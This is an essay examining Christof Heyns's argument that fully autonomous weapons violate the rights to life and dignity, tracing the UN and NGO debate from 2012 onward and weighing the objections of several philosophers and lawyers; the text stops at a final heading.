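# Christof Heyns's "Living a Dignified Life and Dying a Dignified Death" and the dignity argument against autonomous weapons

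## How autonomous weapons became a human rights question, 2012–2015

In 2016 the South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns published *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*, a book chapter about weapons that pick their own targets. He began by observing that the use of force by one person against another had always been "an intensely personal affair". The argument that grew out of the chapter holds that a machine should not decide who dies, however accurately it aims, because such a death denies the victim's dignity. Heyns developed the chapter into an article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), where he stated most plainly that the rights to life and dignity rule out full machine autonomy in the use of force even if it would save many lives.

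Heyns was professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria. In 2010 he also became the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killing to the UN Human Rights Council. He began working on the issue of autonomous weapons in that role and continued after leaving it. According to *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he recorded a video appeal to governments for the group days before his death on 28 March 2021.

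### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) adopted this definition partly because both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wants the weapons banned, had endorsed it. The definition excludes a weapon that flies, navigates and lands by itself if a person performs its "critical functions" of selecting a target and releasing force against it.

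The operator of a remotely piloted drone may sit on another continent, but he or she looks at a screen, chooses the target and presses the button. In Heyns's terms, drones made humans physically absent from the battlefield, and autonomous weapons would make them psychologically absent as well. People would still write the software, set the goals and switch the system on, but nobody would decide at the moment of firing that a particular person should be shot.

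The line is less clear in practice. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can override. Heyns doubted that a supervisor on the loop could always override in practice, since a machine's firing decision may take nanoseconds and rest on data the supervisor cannot inspect, and he was willing to count such a system as autonomous. In 2013 he found no fully autonomous lethal robots in service, but several weapons came close: the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically detects and engages incoming missiles and aircraft; Israel's Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radar emitters; and Samsung sentry robots in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas, which people operated but which also had an "automatic mode". Only the sentry robots bear directly on the dignity argument, which is about force against human beings.

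### The rules of targeting and the right to life

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, has three rules that any such weapon would have to follow. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes a scenario from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, that shows how the rules fit together. A robot aircraft spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire, and later shoots at another tank in a more remote place.

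The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, such as the tank, and forbids attacks on civilians. But a missile aimed at the tank may also kill the people beside it, so distinction alone does not settle the case. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as waiting until the tank has moved away.

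Applying the rules of proportionality and distinction seems to require more than sensors. The value of destroying a tank changes over the course of a battle, and Heyns noted that the legal tests for proportionality rely on notions such as "good faith" and the judgement of a reasonable commander. Distinction might require a machine to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes, or to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender. Still, Heyns thought that on a traditional battlefield, a system that only returned fire might well comply with these rules.

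These rules become a human rights matter through the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects by prohibiting "arbitrary" killing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), a killing in policing is arbitrary unless it was necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. In war, IHL determines whether a killing is arbitrary, so one that breaks the rule of distinction or proportionality also violates the victim's right to life. The state must investigate serious violations and, where appropriate, prosecute them.

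This gave a rapporteur on unlawful killing good reason to look at robots, but it also made the objection depend on the current limits of the technology. If machines came to follow IHL as well as soldiers do, their killings would no longer be arbitrary in this sense, and anyone who still objected would need a different reason.

### Arkin's case for the robots

Arkin thought that machines could eventually comply with the laws of war, and his argument started from how badly people behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army Surgeon General's Office survey of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all of them should be treated as insurgents. Anger and the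 loss of a comrade were associated with more violations. He concluded that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war under such conditions, even with training.

A robot has no need to protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold fire or move closer, even if it might be destroyed. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it need not interpret new information to fit its expectations, a habit Arkin counted among the reasons the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His laboratory worked on an "ethical governor", software that would encode the rules of IHL and block any action that broke them. Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if such machines did outperform soldiers, there might even be a moral imperative to use them.

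Arkin's evidence is lopsided. The survey documents human failings, mostly ones other than bad targeting. "Mistreating" meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, without need. His evidence about machines was a prototype that had run in simulation. He acknowledged that target recognition remained unsolved. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, which excludes the counterinsurgencies his survey figures came from. He did establish that machines should be compared with actual soldiers rather than ideal ones. Heyns accepted that standard and kept to it, writing in 2017 that human compliance with IHL is "appallingly low".

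### The case for keeping the decision human

The philosopher Peter Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separated two questions that Arkin conflates in his comparison. He distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it should make them at all, which testing cannot answer.

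He answered the moral question by arguing that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force without a human judgement, in each case, that the force is legitimate. He claimed that existing law already contains this duty. IHL, he argued, requires combatants to deliberate about the lives at stake, which is not a calculation that software could carry out, and it assumes throughout that combatants are human. Due process is likewise a right to have a person hear the case and question whether the rule fits. On his view, a killing without human judgement is therefore arbitrary, and unlawful, even when the machine hits the right target.

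If Asaro's legal reading works, the objection would no longer depend on engineering. The doubtful step is the inference from what the law assumes to what it requires. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions wrote for human soldiers because there was no other kind, and it does not obviously follow that they forbade machines. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, had called the objection a moral principle that one either accepts or does not. Asaro was trying to show that it also has a basis in law.

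Asaro also had a more practical reply to Arkin's claim that better machines would save civilians. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, it could pass its findings to a soldier, who would then decide. This answers much of the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, but it offers little to commanders who want autonomy for its speed or for use where radio links fail. Asaro added that a badly trained operator who approves targets as they scroll past on a screen may be no better than an automaton. His article mentions dignity only once, in the conclusion, in a list with morality, justice and law.

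Human Rights Watch made the issue a public campaign. In November 2012, it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report, which Human Rights Watch describes as the first major civil society report on the subject, called for banning autonomous weapons before they existed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April 2013. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014) that until the end of 2012 hardly anyone knew of the issue outside a small circle of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers.

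### Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council

Heyns's predecessor as rapporteur, Philip Alston, had asked the UN General Assembly in 2010 for "urgent consideration" of robotic weapons, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of the two men's reports. States first discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report, dated 9 April, to the Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. He told them that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", as UN News reported in *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

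The report is more cautious than that line, and much of it weighs consequences. Heyns feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked machines instead of their own soldiers, and that states would use the weapons for targeted killing far from any battlefield. He also worried that programmers, manufacturers and commanders might each be the wrong person to punish, and wrote that a weapon should count as unlawful if nobody can be held responsible for it. He treated Arkin's side fairly, and considered the possibility that states might one day be obliged to use robots if robots complied better with IHL.

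Then he asked Asaro's second question, whether it is still "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill even if they comply with IHL and save lives on average. Heyns pointed out that this question covers enemy fighters too, whereas the worries about IHL mainly concern civilians. He called it "an overriding consideration" because, if machines may not have this power, no level of technical performance can justify the weapons.

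The report contains several ideas that Heyns would later connect with dignity, though it does not use the word. He wrote that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, and that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation that might have spared someone. He argued that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power of life and death over people. Soldiers can break the law, but they can also do more than it requires and show mercy, and he saw no such capacity in a machine calibrated to the legal minimum.

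Most of this describes what happens to those who kill, and to their societies, when they hand the decision over, and less of it concerns the person killed. Heyns reported Asaro's claim that every death by non-human decision is arbitrary, without fully endorsing it. He also mentioned Sparrow's image of people treated like vermin, adding that it suggests "some kind of mechanized pesticide", but he offered this as evidence of how strongly people react and did not develop it into an argument. The dignity argument later supplied what was still missing, an account of the wrong done to the target, even a lawful target whom the machine correctly identifies.

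Heyns was also cautious in his recommendations, asking each state for a national moratorium rather than the ban Human Rights Watch wanted. The moratorium would cover at least testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons, and would last until there was an international framework. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts, from roboticists to philosophers, that would report within a year. Because a moratorium left open whether to ban the weapons permanently, it could attract people who disagreed on that question, and Arkin endorsed it even though he thought calls for a ban were premature.

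### From the Human Rights Council to a weapons treaty

Governments took the subject to a different forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and whose members decide by consensus. In November 2013 its 117 states parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in Geneva in May 2014. Further meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. Heyns spoke about human rights law at the first meeting, and The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014) reported that Arkin was presenting the opposite case there the same week.

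The same year, Human Rights Watch published *Shaking the Foundations*, which included a chapter on dignity. The chapter briefly argues that machines can comprehend neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss, so letting them decide to take one conflicts with the principle that every person has a worth deserving respect. To support this, it quotes Heyns's 2013 passage on morality and mortality at length. Human Rights Watch was therefore using the word "dignity" for his argument before he explained, in his 2016 chapter, what the word was meant to add.

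Heyns repeatedly pointed out a drawback of moving the debate to the CCW, which deals with weapons of war. Police might also use autonomous weapons against protesters or suspects, and the law on killing is stricter in policing than in war. In 2016 he warned the General Assembly of a "protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not address policing. He also came to prefer the term "autonomous weapons" to the CCW's "lethal autonomous weapons systems", because police versions might carry less-lethal arms. He had already discussed policing in a lecture at Stellenbosch in September 2014, where, as Basson (2014) reported in *Christof Heyns's STIAS Lecture*, he argued that the weapons would further depersonalise the use of force. The 2016 chapter opens with the same idea and covers lethal and non-lethal force in both war and law enforcement.

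Heyns's chapter appeared in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues. The book began at a workshop at the European University Institute near Florence on 24 and 25 April 2014, about three weeks before the first CCW meeting. It has fifteen chapters in seven parts, and Heyns's chapter is the whole of Part I, the introduction. Part III, "Autonomous weapons systems and human dignity", begins with a chapter by the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who doubted that dignity could support the argument.

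## Heyns's argument, 2016–2017

Heyns's 2016 chapter begins with the norms people have developed over millennia for when one human may use force against another. These norms also assign responsibility for violations. Autonomous weapons would remove the human decision-maker, in policing as well as in war.

The 2017 article takes up the same idea but deals only with armed conflict. Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021) returned to both war and policing in *Autonomous Use of Force*. Restricting the argument to war makes it harder to defend, because the law of war, unlike the law on policing, allows the killing of an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment. If killing by machine wrongs even that combatant, it presumably also wrongs a protester or a suspect.

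Heyns repeated the chapter's idea that the response to these weapons will influence how people deal with computers in general. He asked what a machine may not decide if it may decide to kill someone.

### The argument in outline

Heyns did not number his steps, but the reasoning of the 2017 article is roughly this:

1. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, in war as well as in peace.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether force is necessary in the particular case.
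3. People whom the law of war allows others to kill still have a right to dignity, which forbids treating them as mere objects.
4. A machine that decides by itself to kill someone treats that person as an object, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth and no capacity for mercy.
5. A fully autonomous weapon, meaning one over which no meaningful human control remains, kills without any human considering the particular case.
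6. So whenever such a weapon kills a person, the killing violates the rights to life and dignity, even if the target is lawful and nobody else is hurt.
7. The right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival, so the number of lives saved does not settle whether the weapons are acceptable.
8. States should therefore prohibit fully autonomous weapons, even if the weapons would save many lives.

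The fifth step is close to true by definition, given what Heyns means by full autonomy. Most of the dispute is about whether killing without deliberation is arbitrary, whether a machine's decision turns its target into an object, and whether his appeal to a "dignified life" can outweigh the saving of lives.

### Can they do it?

Like Asaro, Heyns separated "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". The first question is whether machines can do what he called proper targeting, meaning targeting that complies with IHL at least as well as human targeting does. He imagined a version of the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. In Heyns's version, experts would examine the results of attacks and try to say whether a human or a machine had chosen the targets. A machine would pass if it consistently matched or beat the humans.

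Heyns thought machines should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier, even under the same rules, just as the law expects more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner. The judges of soldiers accused of wrongdoing also tend to be fellow soldiers, who sympathise with them, and he saw no reason to extend that leniency to machines.

Heyns also did not count a decision as the machine's if a person had already made it. A commander who sends a robot into an area without civilians has already applied the rule of distinction by choosing the area. A programmer who loads one person's face into a recognition system has chosen the target, and if the attack follows soon afterwards, the weapon may not count as fully autonomous.

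Even a very accurate machine will sometimes hit the wrong people, and Heyns returned to his 2013 worry that nobody could be held responsible when it does. He argued that responsibility requires some control, and that jailing a robot would be futile. He expected a society used to algorithms to respond to a battlefield error by asking for technical improvements. He thought this would change what the right to life means, because accountability is part of that right.

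Heyns called objections to autonomous weapons pragmatic if they rest only on these grounds. Better sensors and new liability laws might one day resolve such objections. Even then, the question "Should they do it?" would remain, both for lawful targets and for bystanders whose deaths the rule of proportionality permits.

### Killing without deliberation

Heyns's first reason for answering no comes from the right to life. In 2013 he had only reported Asaro's view that killing without human judgement is always arbitrary, but by 2017 he was defending it. He argued that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds, so they cannot pass such authority on to a machine. In his view, someone must "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary in the particular case, as far as possible. The sign-off can happen somewhere in the process leading to an attack and need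 not cover every shot.

Heyns's argument depends partly on when the decision to kill is made. Human rights law requires police to leave that decision until the last possible moment. The law of war is less strict, but Heyns argued that war, too, is a temporary exception that an ongoing emergency has to justify. A soldier's presence, often at personal risk, is some evidence that the emergency exists. But the people who write a targeting program decide in advance, about hypothetical cases, and even the person who activates the weapon cannot know the full circumstances in which it will fire.

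Heyns also answered the objection that computers are less arbitrary than people because they treat like cases alike. He argued that war seldom presents the same situation twice, and that machines that learn may come to behave differently from one another. Because genocide is also consistent, he did not consider consistency a virtue in itself.

The legal basis for Heyns's argument is less secure. He relied partly on *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights interprets the right to life. The Commission mentions justice, reasonableness and predictability among the considerations that bear on whether a killing is arbitrary, which leaves room for his view. For combat, though, it defers to IHL, which it says does not prohibit militarily necessary force against lawful targets if the attacker observes distinction, proportionality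 and precaution. It does not list human deliberation among these conditions. Heyns therefore still needs Asaro's claim that IHL contains an unwritten requirement of human judgement, which is the doubtful part of Asaro's case.

The same document does state that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. That is institutional support, but it is not independent of Heyns, who contributed to the text and receives particular thanks in the preface.

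### Testing the analogies

Heyns also supported the requirement of deliberation by comparing autonomous weapons with other practices. The closest is the mandatory death penalty, where a legislature decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die. An autonomous weapon likewise applies a general rule to whoever fits it. Many lawyers think mandatory death penalty laws violate the right to life, because no judge can consider whether a lesser punishment would be enough. Heyns cited *Communication No. 806/1998* (2000), a case that Eversley Thompson brought against St Vincent and the Grenadines before the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that oversees the main treaty on civil rights.

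The comparison with sentencing is stronger for policing than for war, because a soldier, unlike a judge, is often not required to consider the individual. Heyns noted that commanders may target categories of people by status, without showing that any one of them poses an immediate threat. In policing, the law does require a reason to kill a particular person. The comparison also implies that the wrong lies in the rigid rule, which human judges and executioners would carry out. By the same reasoning, a human sentry ordered to shoot anyone in uniform who crosses a line would also kill arbitrarily.

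Heyns's example of computer judges better isolates the effect of having a machine decide, because the outcomes are the same and only the decision-maker differs. He suggested that even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's, we would still not accept the computer as dispensing justice, above all in criminal cases. But he supported this claim mainly by appealing to a reaction he expected readers to share, which gives people who do not share it little reason to change their minds. He also conceded that courts differ from battlefields, where decisions respond to an emergency.

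The comparison with torture is the weakest of the four as an argument about deliberation. In the "ticking bomb" scenario, torturing one prisoner would reveal where a bomb is and save many people. Heyns objected that we would be approving torture in the abstract, before any real emergency exists, much as programmers approve killings. Yet the ban on torture is also a general rule that people adopted in advance, and it leaves nothing to the interrogator's judgement, so an objection to deciding in advance would count against the ban as well.

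Heyns's last comparison is with a German law on hijacked aircraft, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an airliner as a last resort, if hijackers were about to use it to kill people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared this provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court reasoned that the state would treat passengers and crew as mere objects if it killed them to save others, and it did not accept that they were doomed anyway. Heyns thought the law was wrong partly because the legislature had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that the state could kill a certain category of people.

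The judgment gives him some support. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could not authorise such killings by statute, and left open how criminal law should treat an order that someone gave anyway. But the court struck down the law even though it already required human deliberation, since the minister had to decide each case. The court also found no violation of dignity where only the attackers were on board, reasoning that holding them to the consequences of their own choices respects them as responsible people.

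This is awkward for Heyns because his hardest case concerns lawful targets, who look more like the attackers than the passengers. The likeness is imperfect, because hijackers can save themselves by turning the plane around, while a conscript asleep in barracks may have no comparable way to avoid being killed. The court was also ruling on the use of force outside a state of war. The case still shows that a respected court has put dignity above saving the larger number of lives, which Heyns needs for his later argument.

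### What dignity adds

Heyns argued that deliberation matters because its absence damages a deeper value, dignity. He held that each person is entitled to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual, even when the law permits others to kill him or her. In his view, an autonomous weapon registers the person as zeros and ones in a calculation, then as an object to destroy. Heyns wrote that death by algorithm treats people like "pests or objects", a phrase quoted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

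On its own, this could merely describe how computers work. Heyns made it more specific by arguing that the target loses any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it.

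Heyns called the case extraordinary and admitted that most people under attack in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the person about to kill them, but he claimed that the chance had so far never been zero. He thought a world that removed it by law would be bleaker for everyone, including people who never face an autonomous weapon, because hope of mercy is part of how people understand their lives.

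He also recast his 2013 point about mercy in terms of two thresholds. Before a soldier kills in war, the attack has to be legal, and then a person has to judge that it is warranted. Machines would remove the second threshold, and so might kill people whom soldiers would have spared. This last point is about how many people die, and it could turn out to be false, or better programming could solve the problem. The claim about objects, however, is supposed to hold even if the machines kill fewer people.

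Heyns considered why it should matter to the dead what killed them. He replied that the harm begins earlier, for people who know that an autonomous weapon may kill them. He also appealed to the difference between a good death and a bad one, the theme of the chapter's title. Drawing on the surgeon Atul Gawande, he compared a life to a story, in which the ending affects the meaning of the whole. He noted that international law forbids some methods of execution even where it permits the death penalty, but he conceded that the comparison is limited, because the same rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer decides to launch it.

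Dignity also concerns the side that uses the weapons. For Heyns, it includes being a moral agent, someone who makes choices and answers for them, and citizens whose army leaves killing to machines lose some of that agency over what their country does in their name. Taking a life, even lawfully, should weigh on somebody's conscience. He believed societies had learned to avoid war partly because people who had fought told others what it had done to them. If machines do the killing, fewer people will have that experience, and there will be less pressure to prevent the next war. This prediction about politics would apply to some extent to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger.

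Heyns tied the two rights together with the phrase "dignified life", which he took from General Comment 3 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Commission wrote there that the African Charter provides for the protection "not only of life in a narrow sense, but of dignified life". The Charter has an explicit right to dignity, which the European Convention on Human Rights lacks, so African law suits the argument well. But the Commission used the phrase mainly to widen what states must do for the living, such as responding to famine and epidemics and preventing deaths in childbirth. Heyns extended it to how the state may kill, a reading that the General Comment allows but does not state.

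### If the machines would save lives

An obvious objection to Heyns's argument is that banning autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths. To use invented figures, if human targeting in a war would kill 100 civilians and fully autonomous targeting would kill 60, a ban would result in 40 more civilian deaths. Heyns raised this objection himself, asking whether defenders of human rights would really give up a technology that saves lives for the sake of "vague considerations such as dignity".

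Heyns's position already reduces the number of extra civilian deaths somewhat, because he did not object to autonomy under meaningful human control. He thought commanders might even have a duty to use it where it improved targeting. If soldiers using the same software, with real power to stop it, would kill 65 civilians (another invented figure), the ban would lead to five extra civilian deaths instead of 40. The figures also leave out enemy fighters. Soldiers might have spared some whom the machines would kill, but Heyns did not estimate how many, and we can't estimate the number from Stigler's story.

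Heyns made several replies to the case where full autonomy would save lives overall. He argued that machines would still make mistakes, possibly with nobody to answer for them, so the civilians' right to life counts both for and against autonomy. He also pointed out that human rights law does not always require the safest option. It forbids torture even where torture would save lives, and it limits mass surveillance even where more surveillance would stop terrorists. Finally, he argued that the right to life does not automatically outrank dignity, because the right to life is a right to a dignified life.

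The reply about dignified life does not explain why the deaths of the 40 civilians matter less than the way in which a lawful target dies. The civilians would presumably like to go on living dignified lives too. The comparison with torture is better. Like the German ruling, it shows that a state may not do certain things even to save more people. But a ban on torture spares the prisoner from torture, while a ban on autonomous weapons may spare the enemy fighter only from being killed by a machine, since a soldier may still lawfully kill him.

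Heyns also left it unclear how strict the prohibition is. At one point he described the choice as a judgement about "all the costs and benefits involved", including dignity. On that view, the machines should be justified if they reduce deaths by enough. Someone who would reject them if they cut deaths from 100 to 60 might accept them if they cut deaths from 100 to one. Elsewhere he treated full autonomy like torture, as something that cannot be justified by saving any number of lives. This fits his conclusion better, but it requires him to show that death by algorithm is a wrong comparable to torture, and his appeal to hope and a good death probably does not show that.

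### How much human control is enough

The argument applies only to weapons without meaningful human control, so which weapons it covers depends on what that phrase means. The British campaign group Article 36 had proposed it as a standard for each individual attack. Heyns took it to mean that the weapon remains a tool and humans remain the real decision-makers, involved closely enough to be accountable if something goes wrong. He thought distance and time were crucial, because a person who chooses a target just before a nearby attack controls more of what happens than someone who wrote a program years earlier.

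Heyns thought it could be enough to meet this standard if people programmed the weapon and then had an opportunity to override its decisions, provided this was "a real power". Humans need not have full control, or even more control than the machine. A supervisor who has time to understand what the machine is about to do, and lets it go ahead, has in effect decided that it should. There is then someone to deliberate and take responsibility, and the target has some chance of mercy. None of this holds if the supervisor has only half a second to react.

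An example from Heyns shows how much autonomy he was prepared to accept. A senior enemy commander is in a building with civilians and with computers that hold valuable information. IHL might permit an air strike that flattens the building, depending on how important the commander is and how many civilians are inside. A different weapon could enter the building, find the commander and attack him while sparing the civilians and the computers. Heyns thought this could count as meaningful human control, because a human identified the specific target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after its release.

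Heyns did not mention an override here. If there is none, the commander has no more chance of appealing for mercy than he would against a fully autonomous weapon, and the machine still finds him by processing data. The difference is that, shortly before the attack, a person has thought about killing this particular man. The example suggests that Heyns's argument depends mostly on deliberation, and that the loss of hope, which he describes vividly, is not enough to make a weapon unacceptable.

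Even so, Heyns did not think the example settled whether states should allow such a weapon. Once it exists, armies may use it where human control is much weaker, and people tend to defer to machines when decisions are complicated. He compared it to the anti-personnel landmine, where he thought the risk of abuse justified a complete ban even though one can imagine a landmine that harms only lawful targets. He therefore wanted states to keep meaningful control over the use of targeting algorithms in war as a whole, as well as in single attacks, which he argued would require a new legal rule.

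## Objections to the dignity argument and the replies, 2016–2026

Suppose a missile kills an enemy conscript asleep in his barracks. The law of war permits the attack, and the blast harms nobody else. In one version of the case, a soldier studies the barracks on a screen and decides to fire. In the other, an algorithm selects the barracks and fires hours after a commander switched it on, and no human has considered whether to kill this man. Heyns held that the algorithm's attack wrongs the conscript in a way that the soldier's need not. His critics have mostly asked what this extra wrong could be, or who suffers it. The case excludes missed shots and civilian deaths, so it tests only the part of the argument that Heyns expected to hold even if the technology improved.

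### Wrongs that nobody feels

Dieter Birnbacher, whose chapter appeared in the same 2016 book as Heyns's, thought people use the word "dignity" too freely. Sharkey (2019) reports in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that he objected to applying it to the human species as a whole or to every immoral act, and to using it merely to express revulsion. He tied dignity to a short list of individual rights: not to suffer severe humiliation, to have some freedom of action, to get help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

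It is hard to find a right on this list that would be violated by a missile fired by an algorithm but not by one fired by a soldier. Birnbacher granted that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, but remote-controlled drones can cause the same dread. He left out soldiers on the ground that they are "part of the game".

Leaving soldiers out is a mistake. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, points out that even soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill have rights about how they are killed, such as rights against treachery and unnecessary suffering. This concession carries some weight because Zając himself rejects the dignity argument. The complaint about the human species is also easy to answer, since, as Sharkey notes, each decision that people hand to a machine could wrong the individual the machine kills.

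Birnbacher's better point is that victims have no reason to care whether their killer understands the value of life. The conscript never learns what selected him as a target, and other people might not either. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) observed that such violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice.

Yet people can be wronged without knowing it. Lim's *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) gives the example of *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero does not know that his whole life is a television programme. Haiden's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) mentions an affair that the betrayed partner never discovers. Neither writer accepts the dignity argument as it stands, but their examples show that the conscript's ignorance does not rule out a wrong against him. Birnbacher's objection therefore requires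 Heyns's defenders to name a specific wrong, but it does not refute his premises.

### Machine guns, viruses and cruise missiles

Adam Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asked whether infantrymen mowed down by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers whom autonomous guns might kill. This comparison damages Heyns's appeal to a good death more than the claim that the machine treats the conscript as an object, because that claim is about how the attacker selects him. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz made this distinction in a 2023 article that Haiden quotes, locating the problem in "the moral character of the targeting process" rather than in the weapon's physical effect.

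Saxton also argued that mercy goes beyond what morality requires in war. He followed the philosopher Michael Walzer in treating soldiers as parties to a kind of contract, under which they give up some rights and gain others. If nobody owes the conscript mercy, he loses nothing he was entitled to when he faces a machine that cannot show it.

A defender of the dignity argument can answer that someone may have a right to ask for a thing without having a right to get it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets people under sentence of death seek a pardon, which the state may refuse. But international humanitarian law gives combatants no comparable right to plead before an attack. It does give them the right to surrender, which a machine would have to respect to comply with that law.

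In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop considered two meanings of dignity. If dignity rests on our ability to direct our own lives, every lethal weapon attacks it, and she could find no reason to single out autonomous ones. If dignity is instead a high rank that all human beings share, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds, then perhaps it is an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. But then a virus also violates the dignity of the people it kills, which Pop found hard to believe.

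The virus is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because ordinarily nobody has chosen to let a virus kill. A commander has chosen to let the algorithm select its targets, so any insult comes from the commander. This difference means the appeal to rank is not absurd, but it does not explain why the commander insults the conscript more by sending a machine to find him than by firing a cruise missile at his address.

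Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that someone who programs a machine to kill civilians violates their dignity, but so does someone who bombs them on purpose. The wrong therefore lies in how people use the weapon. Enemy combatants have no claim against intentional attack, and less protection than civilians against being used as instruments, so it is unclear which of their rights the machine violates.

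Some philosophers reply that when soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, they permit only other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, to attack them. A soldier may then kill the conscript but cannot pass that permission on to a machine. This reply identifies both a wrong and a victim, as the critics had asked. But it depends on a particular reading of an unwritten bargain, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that soldiers simply accept the risk of lawful attack.

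### A wrong to the living

In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), Dan Saxon argued that the algorithm's missile violates the dignity of people who are still alive, but not the conscript's. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that murder in itself is not an "outrage upon personal dignity", which is a separate war crime. The European Court of Human Rights likewise examines killings and degrading treatment under different articles. Saxon concluded that dignity depends on how and why we are treated, "not who or what is treating us".

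The case law supports Saxon less than he suggests. The war crime of outrages upon personal dignity mostly concerns prisoners and others in enemy hands, so its definition does not settle whether a killing can violate dignity. Saxon notes that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sees human life as the basis of dignity, so that a state that violates the right to life also violates dignity.

Saxon himself argued that thinking through hard decisions is part of what gives human beings their worth, and that people who hand the decision to kill to a machine give up some of that worth. He also argued that autonomous combat would be too fast for anyone to notice a machine reasoning badly and stop it, and that studying its records afterwards would not restore the lost chance to think. He admitted that machines might spare soldiers traumatic choices, and that keeping humans in charge might lead to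 more deaths. He still thought the long-term harm of delegation too great, except in extraordinary circumstances.

Heyns had made a similar point about the side that uses the weapons, and Saxon quotes his remark that people who hand over the decision "cease to be moral agents". But Heyns thought that both sides lose dignity, and his case for a prohibition is much weaker if only the attackers do. On Saxon's account, a ban protects the attacking side from a poorer moral life, which seems a weak reason to accept more civilian deaths. The loss is also hard to see in a single launch, because a commander who decides once to rely on an algorithm has still made a moral decision. Saxon's argument works better as an objection to habitual delegation than as an explanation of what is wrong with each killing.

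### Dignity as one argument among several

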